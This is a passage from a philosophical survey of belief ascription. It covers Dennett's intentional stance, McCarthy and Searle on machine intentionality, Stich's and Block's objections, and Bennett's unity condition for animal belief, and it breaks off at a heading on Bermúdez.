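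This contest proves less than it seems to. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that the Martian would be just as baffled by someone who glanced at a slope, saw nothing that could stop a rock, and predicted that the rock would cross a line painted halfway down. He would be baffled whether or not the thing being predicted had beliefs, because Dennett allows him only to calculate forwards from one moment to the next. The stockbroker example is better because it depends on what would have happened if the details had been different, not on anyone's surprise.

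### What makes a pattern real

The stockbroker's order is part of a pattern that holds even when the physical details differ greatly, and that supports predictions about cases that never occur. Observers' interests may affect which patterns they look for, but not whether those patterns exist. Dennett later proposed, in "Real Patterns" (1991), that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The description can be useful even if it gets some items wrong. "He ordered 500 shares" is far shorter than a list of particle positions. Attributing beliefs to the lectern fails this test, because "it stays where it is" is shorter than any description that gives it beliefs.

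The patterns have gaps, since nobody is perfectly rational or remembers everything. When people contradict or deceive themselves, the strategy may not settle what they believe. Dennett says there is then no fact of the matter, just as there may be no correct wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted. A thoroughgoing realist would say that they still have definite beliefs. Two interpretations of one person may also predict about equally well, in which case both patterns exist.

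Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, applied this to his colleague John Searle, who he thought had ignored well-known arguments. He wondered whether Searle had passed over them deliberately, forgotten them or been too impatient to take them in. Each explanation fitted some of the evidence, and Dennett concluded that there might be no deeper fact about what Searle really believed. He added that Searle might think he knew better. Most people in Searle's position probably would, and the possible lack of a deeper fact is one of the harder consequences of the view to accept.

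### The enriched thermostat

We might grant a thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But if we connected the same mechanism to other equipment, it could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the device connects its states with heat in particular. Dennett suggests that the most we should say is that it believes some A is too F, and believes that if it wants A to be less F, it should do K.

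He then imagines improving the device. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. We teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition gives its inner states more functions and leaves fewer other jobs in which the device would still work. If we now connected it to a train, its eye and ear would register the change and its states would change too. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would function, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and this room.

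The test therefore severely constrains what is inside a believer, even though it seems to concern only outward behaviour, because nothing simple could respond to its surroundings in so many ways. Yet Dennett finds no exact moment at which the device starts to represent the room. Even when a system has a rich internal organisation, what its states are about depends partly on where it is. The simple thermostat's state is about this boiler rather than an identical one next door because the thermostat is connected to this one. For the same reason, a person's beliefs about the boiler are about the one in her own cellar, even if an exact copy exists on a distant planet.

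Successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't show that each belief corresponds to a separate item in the head. According to the language of thought hypothesis, the brain codes beliefs in a form built up from parts, much as sentences are built from words. Dennett expected some version of this to be true, because a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations and language is our only model of a system that can do that. But he treated the hypothesis as a further claim about the brain, which could be false even though people are predictable from the stance.

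### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

John McCarthy, a computer scientist who wanted to build intelligent programs, discussed thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He separated the legitimacy of ascribing a belief to a machine from its usefulness, which the predictive test tends to combine. He proposed that the ascription is *legitimate* when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand how the machine is built, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

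McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. Its one goal is that the room should be all right. He considers this legitimate, and does it partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy, but admits that nobody needs it to understand thermostats. Such talk becomes more useful as the system grows. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, because the fault was a stuck valve. If a computer that many people shared refused to run someone's program, perhaps it believed that he had used up his quota, or that it had just run the program. An engineer could often test these ideas without knowing much about the code, which could save a lot of work.

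Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to someone who has its complete program. She may be unable to observe the machine's current state, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. No finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about what the program does. McCarthy notes that all these reasons come from limits on what we can find out. His distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions suggests a different reply to Nozick. The Martians would find it useless to ascribe beliefs to us, but the ascription could still be legitimate, because it would carry the same information whoever made it.

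McCarthy also argues that full knowledge of physics might not be enough to predict behaviour. In John Conway's game Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours, and in principle one could build self-reproducing computers out of them. Even if these "robots" knew the rule and the exact initial state of their world, they couldn't simulate it fast enough to catch up with the present. A shortcut couldn't work in every case either, because a robot that predicted its own next action could then do something else. McCarthy concludes, without claiming a proof, that a robot competing or cooperating with others would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them. Nozick's Martians avoid this difficulty only if they are outside the world they predict.

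A successful prediction can also suggest more beliefs than we can legitimately ascribe. McCarthy thought Dennett had credited the chess programs with too much, since their beliefs were almost all about particular positions. No program of the time could represent the general idea that White might cramp Black's game by putting pressure on a weak pawn, and McCarthy thought this explained many of the programs' failings.

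### Deriving beliefs from prediction

McGregor and Chrisley argue that Dennett's account is circular, because it defines the intentional stance as treating something as having beliefs, and a believer as something whose behaviour can be predicted from that stance. They try to avoid the circularity by imagining a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of a mind.

A scientist is studying a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a machine places the blob on the floor and releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope. Within five seconds the ball drops out of one of two chutes, which are ten centimetres apart. In more than nine trials out of ten, the blob is under that chute within the same five seconds. It never exceeds a certain speed. She wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds.

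The scientist doesn't know how the blob works, so she can't calculate its path from the starting conditions. Suppose its top speed is two centimetres a second. In the last two seconds it can travel at most four centimetres, and each chute is five centimetres from the midline. So if the blob is going to end up under the left chute, it must already be on the left two seconds before the end. She has used a later event to predict an earlier one, without supposing that the later one causes the earlier. McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*. It is useful when the outcome is easier to describe than the starting conditions. Here, "the blob ends up under the chute the ball falls through" replaces a long list of release angles and speeds in which nobody could see a pattern.

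An appendix shows how reliable a prediction this reasoning supports when the regularities are imperfect. Suppose that the release settings send the ball left in half of all trials, that the ball goes where its settings predict 99 per cent of the time, and that the blob ends up under the correct chute for the ball 90 per cent of the time. In 100 trials, about 50 have "left" settings. The blob fails to match the ball in about 10 of the 100, and the ball departs from its settings in about one. Even if all 11 of these failures fall among the 50 trials with "left" settings, the blob still goes left in at least 39 of them, or 78 per cent.

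So far the scientist needs goals but not beliefs to predict the blob's behaviour, and some force like magnetism might be drawing it to the ball. Now she learns that the slope is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum, and the front of the box closes soon after the ball starts rolling. Once it is shut, she switches on a magnetic field inside, which diverts a ball bound for the left chute to the right one. By her earlier reasoning, the blob should go right. But nothing in the closed box can affect the blob, so it should go left, as it would have without the field, and in the story it does. She can predict this by asking what would bring the blob to the ball in a situation that no longer exists. That situation plays the role of a false belief, and being under the ball plays the role of a goal.

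This shows that a prediction needs beliefs as well as goals when something has changed the outcome without affecting the agent, as when Tom moves the toy while Sally is out of the room. McGregor and Chrisley claim only that their conditions are sufficient for this form of reasoning, and they decline to say whether it implies anything about beliefs in the blob itself. Their caution is sensible, because a river might meet the same conditions. A hiker with no map might know only that the water from a certain spring reaches a lake in two days. She can estimate where the water will be tomorrow from the two ends of its journey and its speed. If an earthquake drains the lake overnight, she should expect the water upstream to flow just as it would if the lake were still there. By the same reasoning, the water acts as if it believed the lake were still there. She would not need this reasoning if she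 had a map of the slopes, so the case for belief again depends on what the observer knows.

### Searle on water that behaves as if it had a mind

John Searle thinks that examples like this reveal a basic mistake. He distinguishes three things we might mean when we say that one thing is about another. The woman's belief has *intrinsic* intentionality, meaning that it is about her keys in its own right. A note that reads "keys in kitchen" has only *derived* intentionality, because its meaning depends on the people who use and understand it. Water has neither kind, and merely behaves *as if* it had a mind when it seems to search for the easiest way down a hill.

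Searle argues that people can usefully describe water as if it had a mind, but it has none, so the usefulness of such a description can't be what makes something a believer. He thinks that anyone who denies this will have to attribute minds to everything, since everything behaves with some regularity.

Dennett replied that he had stated and answered a version of this argument himself, and referred readers to his discussion of the lectern. That answer, applied to water, rejects the first premise. We can predict from the slope of the land everything we could predict from the water's supposed wishes, so the mental description is not useful in the way the test requires. This answers the water example, but Searle could use a chess computer instead. The intentional stance does help people play against one, and Searle would still say that the computer has no beliefs of its own.

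Searle's deeper reason is his Connection Principle, which holds that a state in us can be about something only if we could in principle become conscious of that state. It implies that no amount of as-if intentionality is enough for real intentionality. Dennett tests the principle by supposing that researchers find three states in a spider's nervous system, one representing the position of a fly in the web, another the best route to it, and a third the second-best route. According to Searle, this description is literally true if the spider is conscious and only a metaphor if it isn't, and consciousness is either on or off. But Searle also says he has no idea whether crabs or grasshoppers are conscious. The researchers could therefore predict the spider's behaviour perfectly and still have no way of knowing whether their description was literal or metaphorical.

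Dennett adds that Searle has to treat biological functions the same way. If body parts have functions only relative to our interests, a biologist who says that eagles' wings are for flying is no nearer the truth than one who says they are for displaying feathers. These consequences are serious, but they don't show that Searle is wrong, and someone who expects some facts about other minds to be out of reach may accept them. They do make his distinction between real and as-if belief hard to use, because it gives researchers no way to find out which a spider has.

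### Stich on people who make mistakes

Another objection, from Stich (2011) in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, is that if Dennett's account were right, we could not describe our own errors. Dennett's method attributes to a system the beliefs it *ought* to have, and no system ought to contradict itself or overlook what follows from its beliefs. Yet people do both, and we explain their behaviour by saying so. For example, an astronaut whose computer has failed might work out a setting by hand, make a mistake and send his craft into a spin. We would say that he miscalculated and so formed a false belief. Stich argues that we could not say this of an ideally rational system, because such a system never miscalculates.

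Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. One, the "hard line", keeps the ideal and says that belief language no longer applies when people fall short of it. When a prediction fails, we first suspect that the person lacked some information or had other priorities. If that doesn't help, we stop explaining the behaviour by beliefs and look for a fault in the design. Stich answers with the example of a boy who gives him too little change at a lemonade stand. His first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

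Some mistakes make us doubt our account of what someone believes. Stich compares two employees at a factory where there was an explosion. Oscar, an engineer, had data that logically implied there was a danger, but nobody could have known this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We can easily say that Oscar did not believe what followed from his data. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He claims that he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We can't make sense of this, so we look for a hidden motive.

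Appealing to evolution does not justify the hard line. Dennett holds that natural selection has designed people to believe what they ought to, but Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or rational. For example, an animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything that looks similar will have many false beliefs about food, but those beliefs may help it live longer.

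On the "soft line", we start from perfect rationality and adjust for the limits of human memory and reasoning. Dennett himself recommends this when he says that we revise downwards. Stich prefers this reply but sees no need for the ideal. On his view, we compare other people with ourselves, and familiar mistakes cause no trouble because we make them too. He also doubts that there is a general answer to what a system ought to believe. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog should believe that there is a fly to its right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will follow if it flicks out its tongue.

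The soft line saves the predictive test, since we can predict the boy better if we allow for his mistakes in arithmetic. But if we could attribute any kind of irrationality we liked, we could count the lectern as a believer again by saying that it wants to leave and never works out how. Allowing for mistakes has to improve our predictions of what the system will do next. It does with the boy, who will probably get the next customer's change wrong as well.

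### The same behaviour from a different inside

If being predictable is all there is to being a believer, it shouldn't matter what produces the behaviour. Stich retells Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program closely models the processes in Mary's head, while Sally's uses a quite different method to produce the same actions. Attributing Mary's beliefs to each of the three predicts their behaviour equally well, so the intentional stance gives no reason to distinguish between them.

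Ned Block, a philosopher who opposes this approach, imagined an extreme case in which a machine holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a stored table. Programmers have worked out in advance every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever the questioner types, the machine finds a conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, and we could predict them by asking what a sensible person would say. But it does no reasoning about what it is asked. If we are sure that the machine has no beliefs about the weather when it chats about the weather, predictability can't be sufficient for belief.

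One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a questioner had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, the table would need 10<sup>30</sup> entries just for the tenth reply. Dennett pointed out in 1981 that designers face this kind of explosion whenever they try to make a system's behaviour more varied, and that the brain must have some compact way of avoiding it. So in the actual world, anything whose behaviour we can predict extensively from the intentional stance is very unlikely to be working from a table, and successful prediction is good evidence of a rich inner organisation. But this doesn't show that belief is nothing more than being predictable, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too.

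A bolder reply is that the machine does have beliefs, however it works, but Dennett seems unwilling to go this far in a similar case. Stich quotes him admitting that we would have to think again about believers if some "people" turned out to be puppets that Martians operated by remote control. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If the discovery would make us stop attributing beliefs to them, we must have been assuming something about how their behaviour came about.

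Defenders of the predictive test could answer that we had only drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The puppets' behaviour shows a real pattern of belief and desire, but the beliefs belong to the Martians. Similarly, the sensible replies in the table show what its programmers knew about conversation. This answer is reasonable in both cases, but we can't justify it from the behaviour alone, because we also have to know where the behaviour comes from.

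## One goal served by many mechanisms: Bennett's condition

Bennett agrees with Dennett that we find out what an animal believes by looking for patterns in its behaviour. But he thinks a pattern justifies belief-desire explanation only if no single mechanism accounts for all of it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett argues that Dennett often seems to rely on this condition without making it part of his theory. If Dennett included it, he would no longer have to count thermostats as having beliefs.

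Bennett calls his requirement the unity condition. A system really has beliefs and desires only if some class of its inputs and outputs satisfies two clauses:

(i) A single belief-desire account covers the class. There is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system behaved as it did because it thought this was the way to get G.

(ii) No one mechanistic generalization covers the class.

A thermostat can pass for a very simple example of the first clause, since it can be said to "want" the room warmer and "think" that closing the switch will warm it. It fails the second clause because the simple mechanism of its switch explains everything it does. Bennett concludes that the belief-desire account of the thermostat is false, not just unnecessary.

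Some machines have even less claim to beliefs and goals than a thermostat. Ned Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he compared the second state to wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does anything to get coins. Because it doesn't act to achieve any goal, it has nothing that even resembles belief and desire.

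A harder case is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. We might well say that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. But suppose we discover that one fairly simple mechanism controls all of this, with the fly's nearness triggering the tongue and its position setting the direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond with "Oh, so that's all it was!" and to give up the belief-desire explanation. The tongue can go in many directions, but the same mechanism works each time with different settings.

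An animal meets Bennett's condition if it tracks rabbits by smell, sound and sight, and runs, climbs, digs or keeps still as the hunt requires. Bennett argues that this variety is itself good evidence against a single underlying mechanism, even if we know little about animals' nervous systems, because the animal is using different senses and different muscles.

Behaviour can meet Bennett's condition to varying degrees. Belief-desire explanation is fully justified if thousands of mechanisms produce the pattern of behaviour, and unjustified if only one does. In many cases in between, Bennett calls such an explanation "permissible but not very good".

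### Sensory and evidential kinds

If any list of rules joined with "and" counted as one generalization, nothing would satisfy the second clause. Bennett therefore counts a mechanistic generalization as single only if all its inputs belong to one *sensory kind* and all its outputs to one *motor kind*, apart from differences in the settings of a few parameters.

A sensory kind, such as a certain smell or a dark patch against the sky, groups inputs by what they are like in themselves. An *evidential kind* groups them by what they are evidence of. A roar, a paw print and a glimpse of spotted fur have no sound, shape or colour in common, but each is evidence of a leopard. Similarly, a motor kind groups movements by how the body moves, while an *instrumental kind* groups them by what they are likely to achieve. Climbing a tree and lying still use different muscles, but either may help an animal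 escape.

Inputs belong to one sensory kind if they are alike for the animal, even if they don't seem alike to us. Suppose an animal reacts whenever another animal nearby is frightened, and it detects the same distinctive smell each time. These inputs belong to one sensory kind, even though we may see nothing in common between the occasions except evidence of fear.

The grouping also has to allow for mistakes. If an animal hunting rabbits digs where it hears scratching and finds a rat, digging there would not have caught a rabbit. Bennett would still count this as an attempt to catch one, because to the animal's senses the situation was significantly like others in which there was a rabbit and digging would probably have caught it.

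Bennett's condition requires only the inputs to vary. An animal that gives the same cry at dozens of different signs of a predator can meet it, although its output never changes. Bennett adopted this view after a criticism by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. Bennett thinks the reverse, in which the same input leads to different outputs that each serve the goal, would be magic. If exactly the same smell led an animal to dig on some occasions and climb on others, and it usually got food either way, nothing could explain how it managed to do the right thing.

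Sometimes a mechanistic description and a description in terms of beliefs and goals both fit the same behaviour. A creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We could also say that it does something to get food whenever it has evidence of food. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, explains why we should prefer the mechanistic description. Mechanism is the default unless belief language groups cases that mechanism would leave separate, and here the rule about the chemical already covers every case. Bennett suggests that the mechanistic description might be preferable even if it needed two or three rules to cover them.

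We can often find out which grouping is right by changing the circumstances. Suppose an animal makes the same movements whenever it smells a leopard, and these movements usually get it to safety. The smell alone might be triggering them. Bennett would look for occasions when the animal has other evidence of a leopard, or needs a different movement to escape. The animal may need several trials to learn what the new evidence means. If it avoids leopards on these occasions too, the belief-desire generalization holds where the rule about the smell fails or doesn't apply.

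Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, describes research on cockerels by Peter Marler's team that shows how hard it is to rule out a lower-level description. A cockerel that sees an apparent predator is most likely to give an alarm call if a hen is in the next cage. It is less likely to call if its neighbour is another cockerel, and almost never does if the cage is empty or holds a bird of another species. The call is therefore not a reflex triggered by the predator alone. But the cockerel can see its neighbour when it sees the predator, so it might be responding automatically to the two sights together. Bennett wanted to know what it would do if it had only indirect evidence of a hen, and whether experience could change what it treated as evidence. He guessed that the results would show only slightly more complicated hard wiring.

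### An invented hunter

An invented example illustrates what a belief-desire generalization adds. A predator hunts rabbits using six kinds of cue: scent, tracks, scratching, rustling, squeals and a glimpse of ears. It hunts on five kinds of terrain: open grass, woodland, snow, rocks and riverbank. Each combination of cue and terrain leads to a different movement. For example, when it hears scratching in a riverbank, it digs, but when it hears scratching among rocks, it waits beside the gap. When it glimpses ears on open grass, it crawls forward and then sprints.

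To describe this behaviour by sensory and motor kinds, we need 6 × 5 = 30 input-output rules, each stating which movement follows a given cue on a given terrain. One belief-desire generalization covers all 30 cases: the predator wants rabbits and does what it thinks will catch one. To predict a particular movement, we also need to know what each cue indicates and what works on each terrain. But these are facts about rabbits and the ground, and we can discover many of them without watching the predator.

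If we add a seventh cue, the thump a rabbit makes with its hind foot, the 30 rules imply nothing about the five new combinations of thump and terrain. Nobody has yet seen how this predator reacts to a thump, so we would have to observe each combination and write five more rules. The belief-desire generalization already predicts that if the predator takes the thump as a sign of a rabbit, then on each of the five terrains it will do something likely to catch a rabbit that has just thumped there.

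These predictions could turn out wrong. If the predator ignored thumps everywhere, we might conclude only that it doesn't know what they mean. But if thumps regularly made it do things that had no chance of catching a rabbit, we would have to doubt that the generalization describes how it hunts.

By contrast, a belief-desire generalization doesn't simplify our account of a thermostat. The switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and these two rules already describe its behaviour. If we say instead that the thermostat does what it thinks will keep the room near 68, we can't predict when the switch will move until we add that it thinks the room is too cold at 66 and too warm at 70, which only restates the two rules. The generalization also misleads us about new cues. Frost on the window is evidence that the room is cold, but an ordinary thermostat will not respond to it.

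The invented hunter has 30 rules. With only two or three, a mechanistic explanation might still be preferable, while Bennett's clearest cases have thousands. On his scale, the hunter is a much better candidate for beliefs than the thermostat, but a weaker one than a real animal that can use many more cues and movements.

### Why the collection must not be a coincidence

The unity condition alone doesn't justify the prediction about the thump. Bennett illustrates this with a man called Joe. Of the cities he knows, Joe hates exactly those whose government has a ward system. There are about forty, and he hates each for a different reason. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" covers every case, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit, and it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits.

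The hunter's 30 mechanisms might be like Joe's hatreds. If they are in the same body by chance, then all 30 helping to catch rabbits is no evidence that there is a 31st that does. We could still predict that the animal will dig when it hears scratching in a riverbank, because it has often done so, but we would be relying on a single mechanism and not on anything the animal wants. Bennett admits that he completely overlooked this problem when he wrote *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976).

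Bennett asks for an explanation of why an animal has many mechanisms *that make it a rabbit-catcher*, since only this would lead us to expect more of them. A common cause is not enough. If one bad dream had made Joe hate both Chicago and Detroit, we still couldn't infer one hatred from the other. Similarly, one huge, lucky mutation might give an animal all 30 mechanisms at once. This would explain why it has these particular mechanisms, but not why it has many that make it a rabbit-catcher.

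Evolution can provide such an explanation. Many mechanisms arose by mutation in the animal's ancestors, and some survived because they helped to catch rabbits. If selection favoured these 30 mechanisms for that reason, it probably favoured others too. A designer who put the mechanisms in so that the animal would catch rabbits would be an equally good explanation. This requirement resembles Wright's account of goals, but Bennett imposes it because a belief-desire explanation would otherwise fail his test that it must license predictions.

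Learning can also provide the explanation. If an animal wants rabbits and can learn from experience what works, we can expect it to drop methods that fail and pick up new ones that succeed. Bennett argues that either evolution or learning would be enough on its own. He imagines animals with a vast set of useful instincts and no ability to learn, which would do well until their surroundings changed and then be in serious trouble. He doubts that such animals exist, but if they did, their evolution would let us predict their behaviour from their goals. He also imagines an animal that can learn, and that acquires a new goal and the means of pursuing it through an absurdly unlikely set of mutations. We could predict its behaviour from its goal because it would adjust its methods.

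Evolution supports the prediction about the thump only if many of the hunter's ancestors met thumping rabbits, since selection could not otherwise have favoured a response to them. Learning supports it only if this hunter has come across thumps before, or something similar enough to generalise from, though we need not have seen this happen.

We also don't need to know an animal's evolutionary history to work out what it thinks. Dennett holds that we can't say what an animal believes without assumptions about what natural selection designed it to do. Bennett replies that people explained each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. On his view, we learn what an animal thinks and wants, if it thinks or wants anything, from how it deals with its surroundings. Evolution or learning then makes it reasonable to use that account for new predictions.

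The extra requirement also helps with a case from Bennett's 1976 book, an imaginary lake whose behaviour tends to preserve the local wildlife. Bennett had claimed that the only reason the lake lacked a goal was that a simple mechanism could explain everything it did. Readers objected that something else was missing, and he came to agree. Even if many mechanisms had been at work in the lake, we would have needed some reason to think it was more than luck that they all protected the wildlife.

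### Objections from Davidson and Peacocke

Davidson took the unity condition to imply that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs when someone discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. That would be absurd, since a discovery can't change what a chameleon thinks. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. If one simple mechanism controls the chameleon's tongue, the belief-desire explanation of its flick was wrong all along, and the discovery only corrects our mistake.

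This is a good reply, and Davidson accepts a similar distinction. In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his essay "Rational Animals", he describes someone who has no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by moving as it does. This observer may be justified in attributing the desire and belief, but he is mistaken. Davidson's better explanation is that the missile moves as it does because people with that desire and those beliefs designed it. He prefers this explanation partly because it doesn't credit the missile with the range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. This is close to Bennett's complaint about thermostats, although Davidson goes much further and requires language.

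Bennett's reply leaves our claims about beliefs open to correction. The risk is much smaller than for Descartes' argument, which Bennett thought would fail if physiology succeeded, because Bennett already assumes that physical causes fully explain human behaviour. His unity condition would rule out human beliefs only if all the relevant behaviour fitted one simple pattern of stimulus and movement, and we can already see that it doesn't. The risk is more serious for an animal we know less well, which might be responding to a smell or a high-pitched sound that we haven't noticed.

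Peacocke objects that if a creature had only one way of catching flies, the condition would make any belief-desire explanation of its fly-catching spurious. Bennett answers that having "only one way" could mean two things. The creature might make one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, in which case he sees no strong intuition that it has thoughts about flies. Or it might make one kind of movement in response to many different clues, which does look like thought, but then it satisfies the condition.

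This answer works for a creature whose whole life is as simple as its fly-catching, but it is less convincing for one that is complicated in other ways. A man's only way of dealing with flies might be to swat them with a newspaper whenever he sees one, yet nobody would conclude that he doesn't want to get rid of them. But the condition requires only that *some* class of a system's behaviour pass, and much of what the man does will pass easily. Bennett similarly thinks, elsewhere, that it may be reasonable to explain an animal's simple routine by beliefs and desires if the rest of its behaviour is complex enough to justify crediting it with them. Peacocke's case is therefore a good reason to apply the condition to the whole animal before ruling out beliefs in any one part of its behaviour.

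### Why the condition is not sufficient

Bennett claims only that this kind of unity is necessary for belief. A system that has it may still have no beliefs. Block's conversation machine, which uses a stored table of replies, shows why Bennett is right to be careful. Its programmers chose the replies to be sensible, so it is no coincidence that they all are. Anyone who is still sure that the machine has no beliefs must think that belief requires more than this unity.

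Bennett suspects that part of what is missing concerns how input leads to output. He cites Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following rules. Bennett thinks it indicates that some inner routes from input to output don't count as thinking, though we learn almost nothing from it about which ones do. He suggests that two input-output links may have to be more likely to share some of their machinery if they serve the same goal than if they don't.

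The invented hunter's brain might contain 30 separate mechanisms, one for each combination of cue and terrain. Alternatively, all six cues might feed into one record of where the rabbit is, and a further mechanism might combine that record with the terrain to select a movement. An observer might see the same 30 movements in either case. But to start using the thump, the first brain would need five new mechanisms, one for each terrain, while the second would need only one new link, from the thump to the record. So if the hunter had a shared record, we would have better reason to expect it to use a new cue on every terrain once it had learned what the cue meant.

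Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, does not settle whether belief requires any such shared item. He imagines discovering that an animal's complex behaviour depends on thousands of different though interrelated mechanisms, with no one item responsible for the overall pattern. Sometimes he is strongly inclined to ask why we shouldn't still say that the animal has the belief we attributed to it, which would make having a belief just a matter of behaving in a certain way. At other times he writes as if something inside the animal must unite the cases for the animal itself.

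The condition also leaves out how perception can affect behaviour later. A hunter that has just eaten may walk past a burrow, then return to it when hungry. Seeing the burrow changed what the hunter was disposed to do, although it did not respond immediately. Bennett thinks that real thinking always involves such changes, and that perhaps nothing without them could count as a thinker. Input-output rules describing these changes would be astronomically numerous and complicated, and he regards this as the reason for supposing that animals have inner cognitive states at all.

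### Morgan's canon

The preference for mechanism over belief resembles Morgan's canon, a rule in the study of animals named after the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, if two hypotheses explain an animal's behaviour equally well, we should choose the one that attributes the lower mental capacities. Bennett calls it the economy rule. For example, unless we have further evidence, we should say that a dog is digging because it thinks there is a bone there, and not because it remembers burying one and thinks that buried bones stay put.

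In 1990, Bennett thought that without this rule the study of animal minds would be too undisciplined to be worth doing. By 1991 he had decided that the rule was only advice. If two hypotheses predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is right. Until then, we can use the rule to decide which result to expect. On Earth this may be good advice, because most animals' mental lives are fairly simple. But Bennett points out that it would be bad advice on a planet where even vaguely goal-seeking behaviour involved sophisticated thought. It may even be bad advice about human infants and chimpanzees.

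Two hypotheses can also predict the same behaviour. Bennett gives the example of an animal that can recognise groups of one, two or three, and can tell whether two groups are equal in number. On one hypothesis, it has no concept of four. On the other, it has the concept, but something prevents the animal from using it except when comparing a group of four with other groups. We should normally prefer the first, because the second adds a concept and an obstacle that aren't needed to explain the behaviour. But the second might be better if our best theory of how the animal thinks implied that it had the concept, and we had found similar obstacles elsewhere in its thinking. We choose between the hypotheses on general grounds of simplicity, without a special rule for minds.

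The unity condition has support independent of Morgan's canon, though Bennett suggested that it might be a special case of the canon. So even if the canon is only advice, the condition need not be. If a belief-desire generalization covers the same cases as one simple mechanism, it groups nothing that the mechanism leaves separate, so we would lose nothing by giving it up, even on a planet full of sophisticated thinkers.

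The lower of two hypotheses can also differ from the simpler one, as in a case that Bennett uses repeatedly. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to *believe* that there is a leopard nearby. The second hypothesis is higher because it credits the monkey with a thought about a thought. If the others always climb, we don't need the second hypothesis. Even if the monkey sometimes called when the others were already in the trees, that wouldn't support the second hypothesis, since the monkey might want them to stay there.

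Now suppose that the others run, freeze, climb or dig, depending on their circumstances, and that each response makes sense if there is a leopard nearby. To avoid mentioning beliefs, we would have to suppose that the caller wants them to run in one situation, freeze in another, and so on through a long list. Bennett thinks it is simpler to say that the caller wants them to act appropriately to the fact that there is a leopard nearby. He counts this as evidence that the caller wants them to believe there is one, so the higher hypothesis would be the simpler one.

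Even this is not enough, because all these responses have the same result: the others don't get eaten. The caller may have learned that calling leads to this result and want nothing more. To rule that out, Bennett requires information with many uses that don't all serve one further end. For example, the caller might tell the others about an object they could eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. Bennett recognised that this might be more than any real nonhuman animal could achieve. But he thought it was too early to say, and he found some observations of chimpanzees suggestive.

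## What it takes for an inner state to represent

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The tap briefly stretches the large muscle at the front of the thigh. Receptors in the muscle respond to the stretch, and their nerve fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, where they connect directly with the cells that make the same muscle contract. The contraction straightens the leg. The reflex doesn't depend on the brain, and the leg moves before the patient could decide to move it.

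Anyone who knows the pathway can predict that a tap will produce a kick, so we don't need to say that the patient kicked because he believed he was losing his balance, even though reflexes of this kind help to keep people upright. The supposed belief would also lead us to expect things that don't happen. Someone who thought he was falling would grab the edge of the table. He would also stop kicking once he realised that the doctor was only testing his reflexes, whereas real patients go on kicking.

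A learned blink can be explained without mentioning belief, though it may seem natural to mention it. A puff of air on the eye makes the lid close through a reflex in the brainstem. If a tone comes shortly before each puff, people and rabbits gradually start to blink at the tone, so that the lid is already closing when the air arrives. Physiologists have traced this learned blink to the cerebellum, which receives signals from both the tone and the puff. Repeated pairing changes the connections there until the tone alone sets off the blink. If we know this and the usual delay between tone and puff, we can predict when the lid will close. Saying that the rabbit believed something was coming would add to the explanation only if the belief also affected what else the rabbit did, for instance by making it turn its head away. A person in the same experiment may well believe that a puff is coming,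 and may say so, but her eyelid can learn to close without that belief.

Reflexes can go against what someone believes. Charles Darwin recorded in *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872) that he once put his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the zoo, determined not to move back if it struck. When it did, he jumped back a yard or two. He knew he was safe, so anyone predicting his movements from his beliefs would have expected him to stay still.

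### Bermúdez's four conditions

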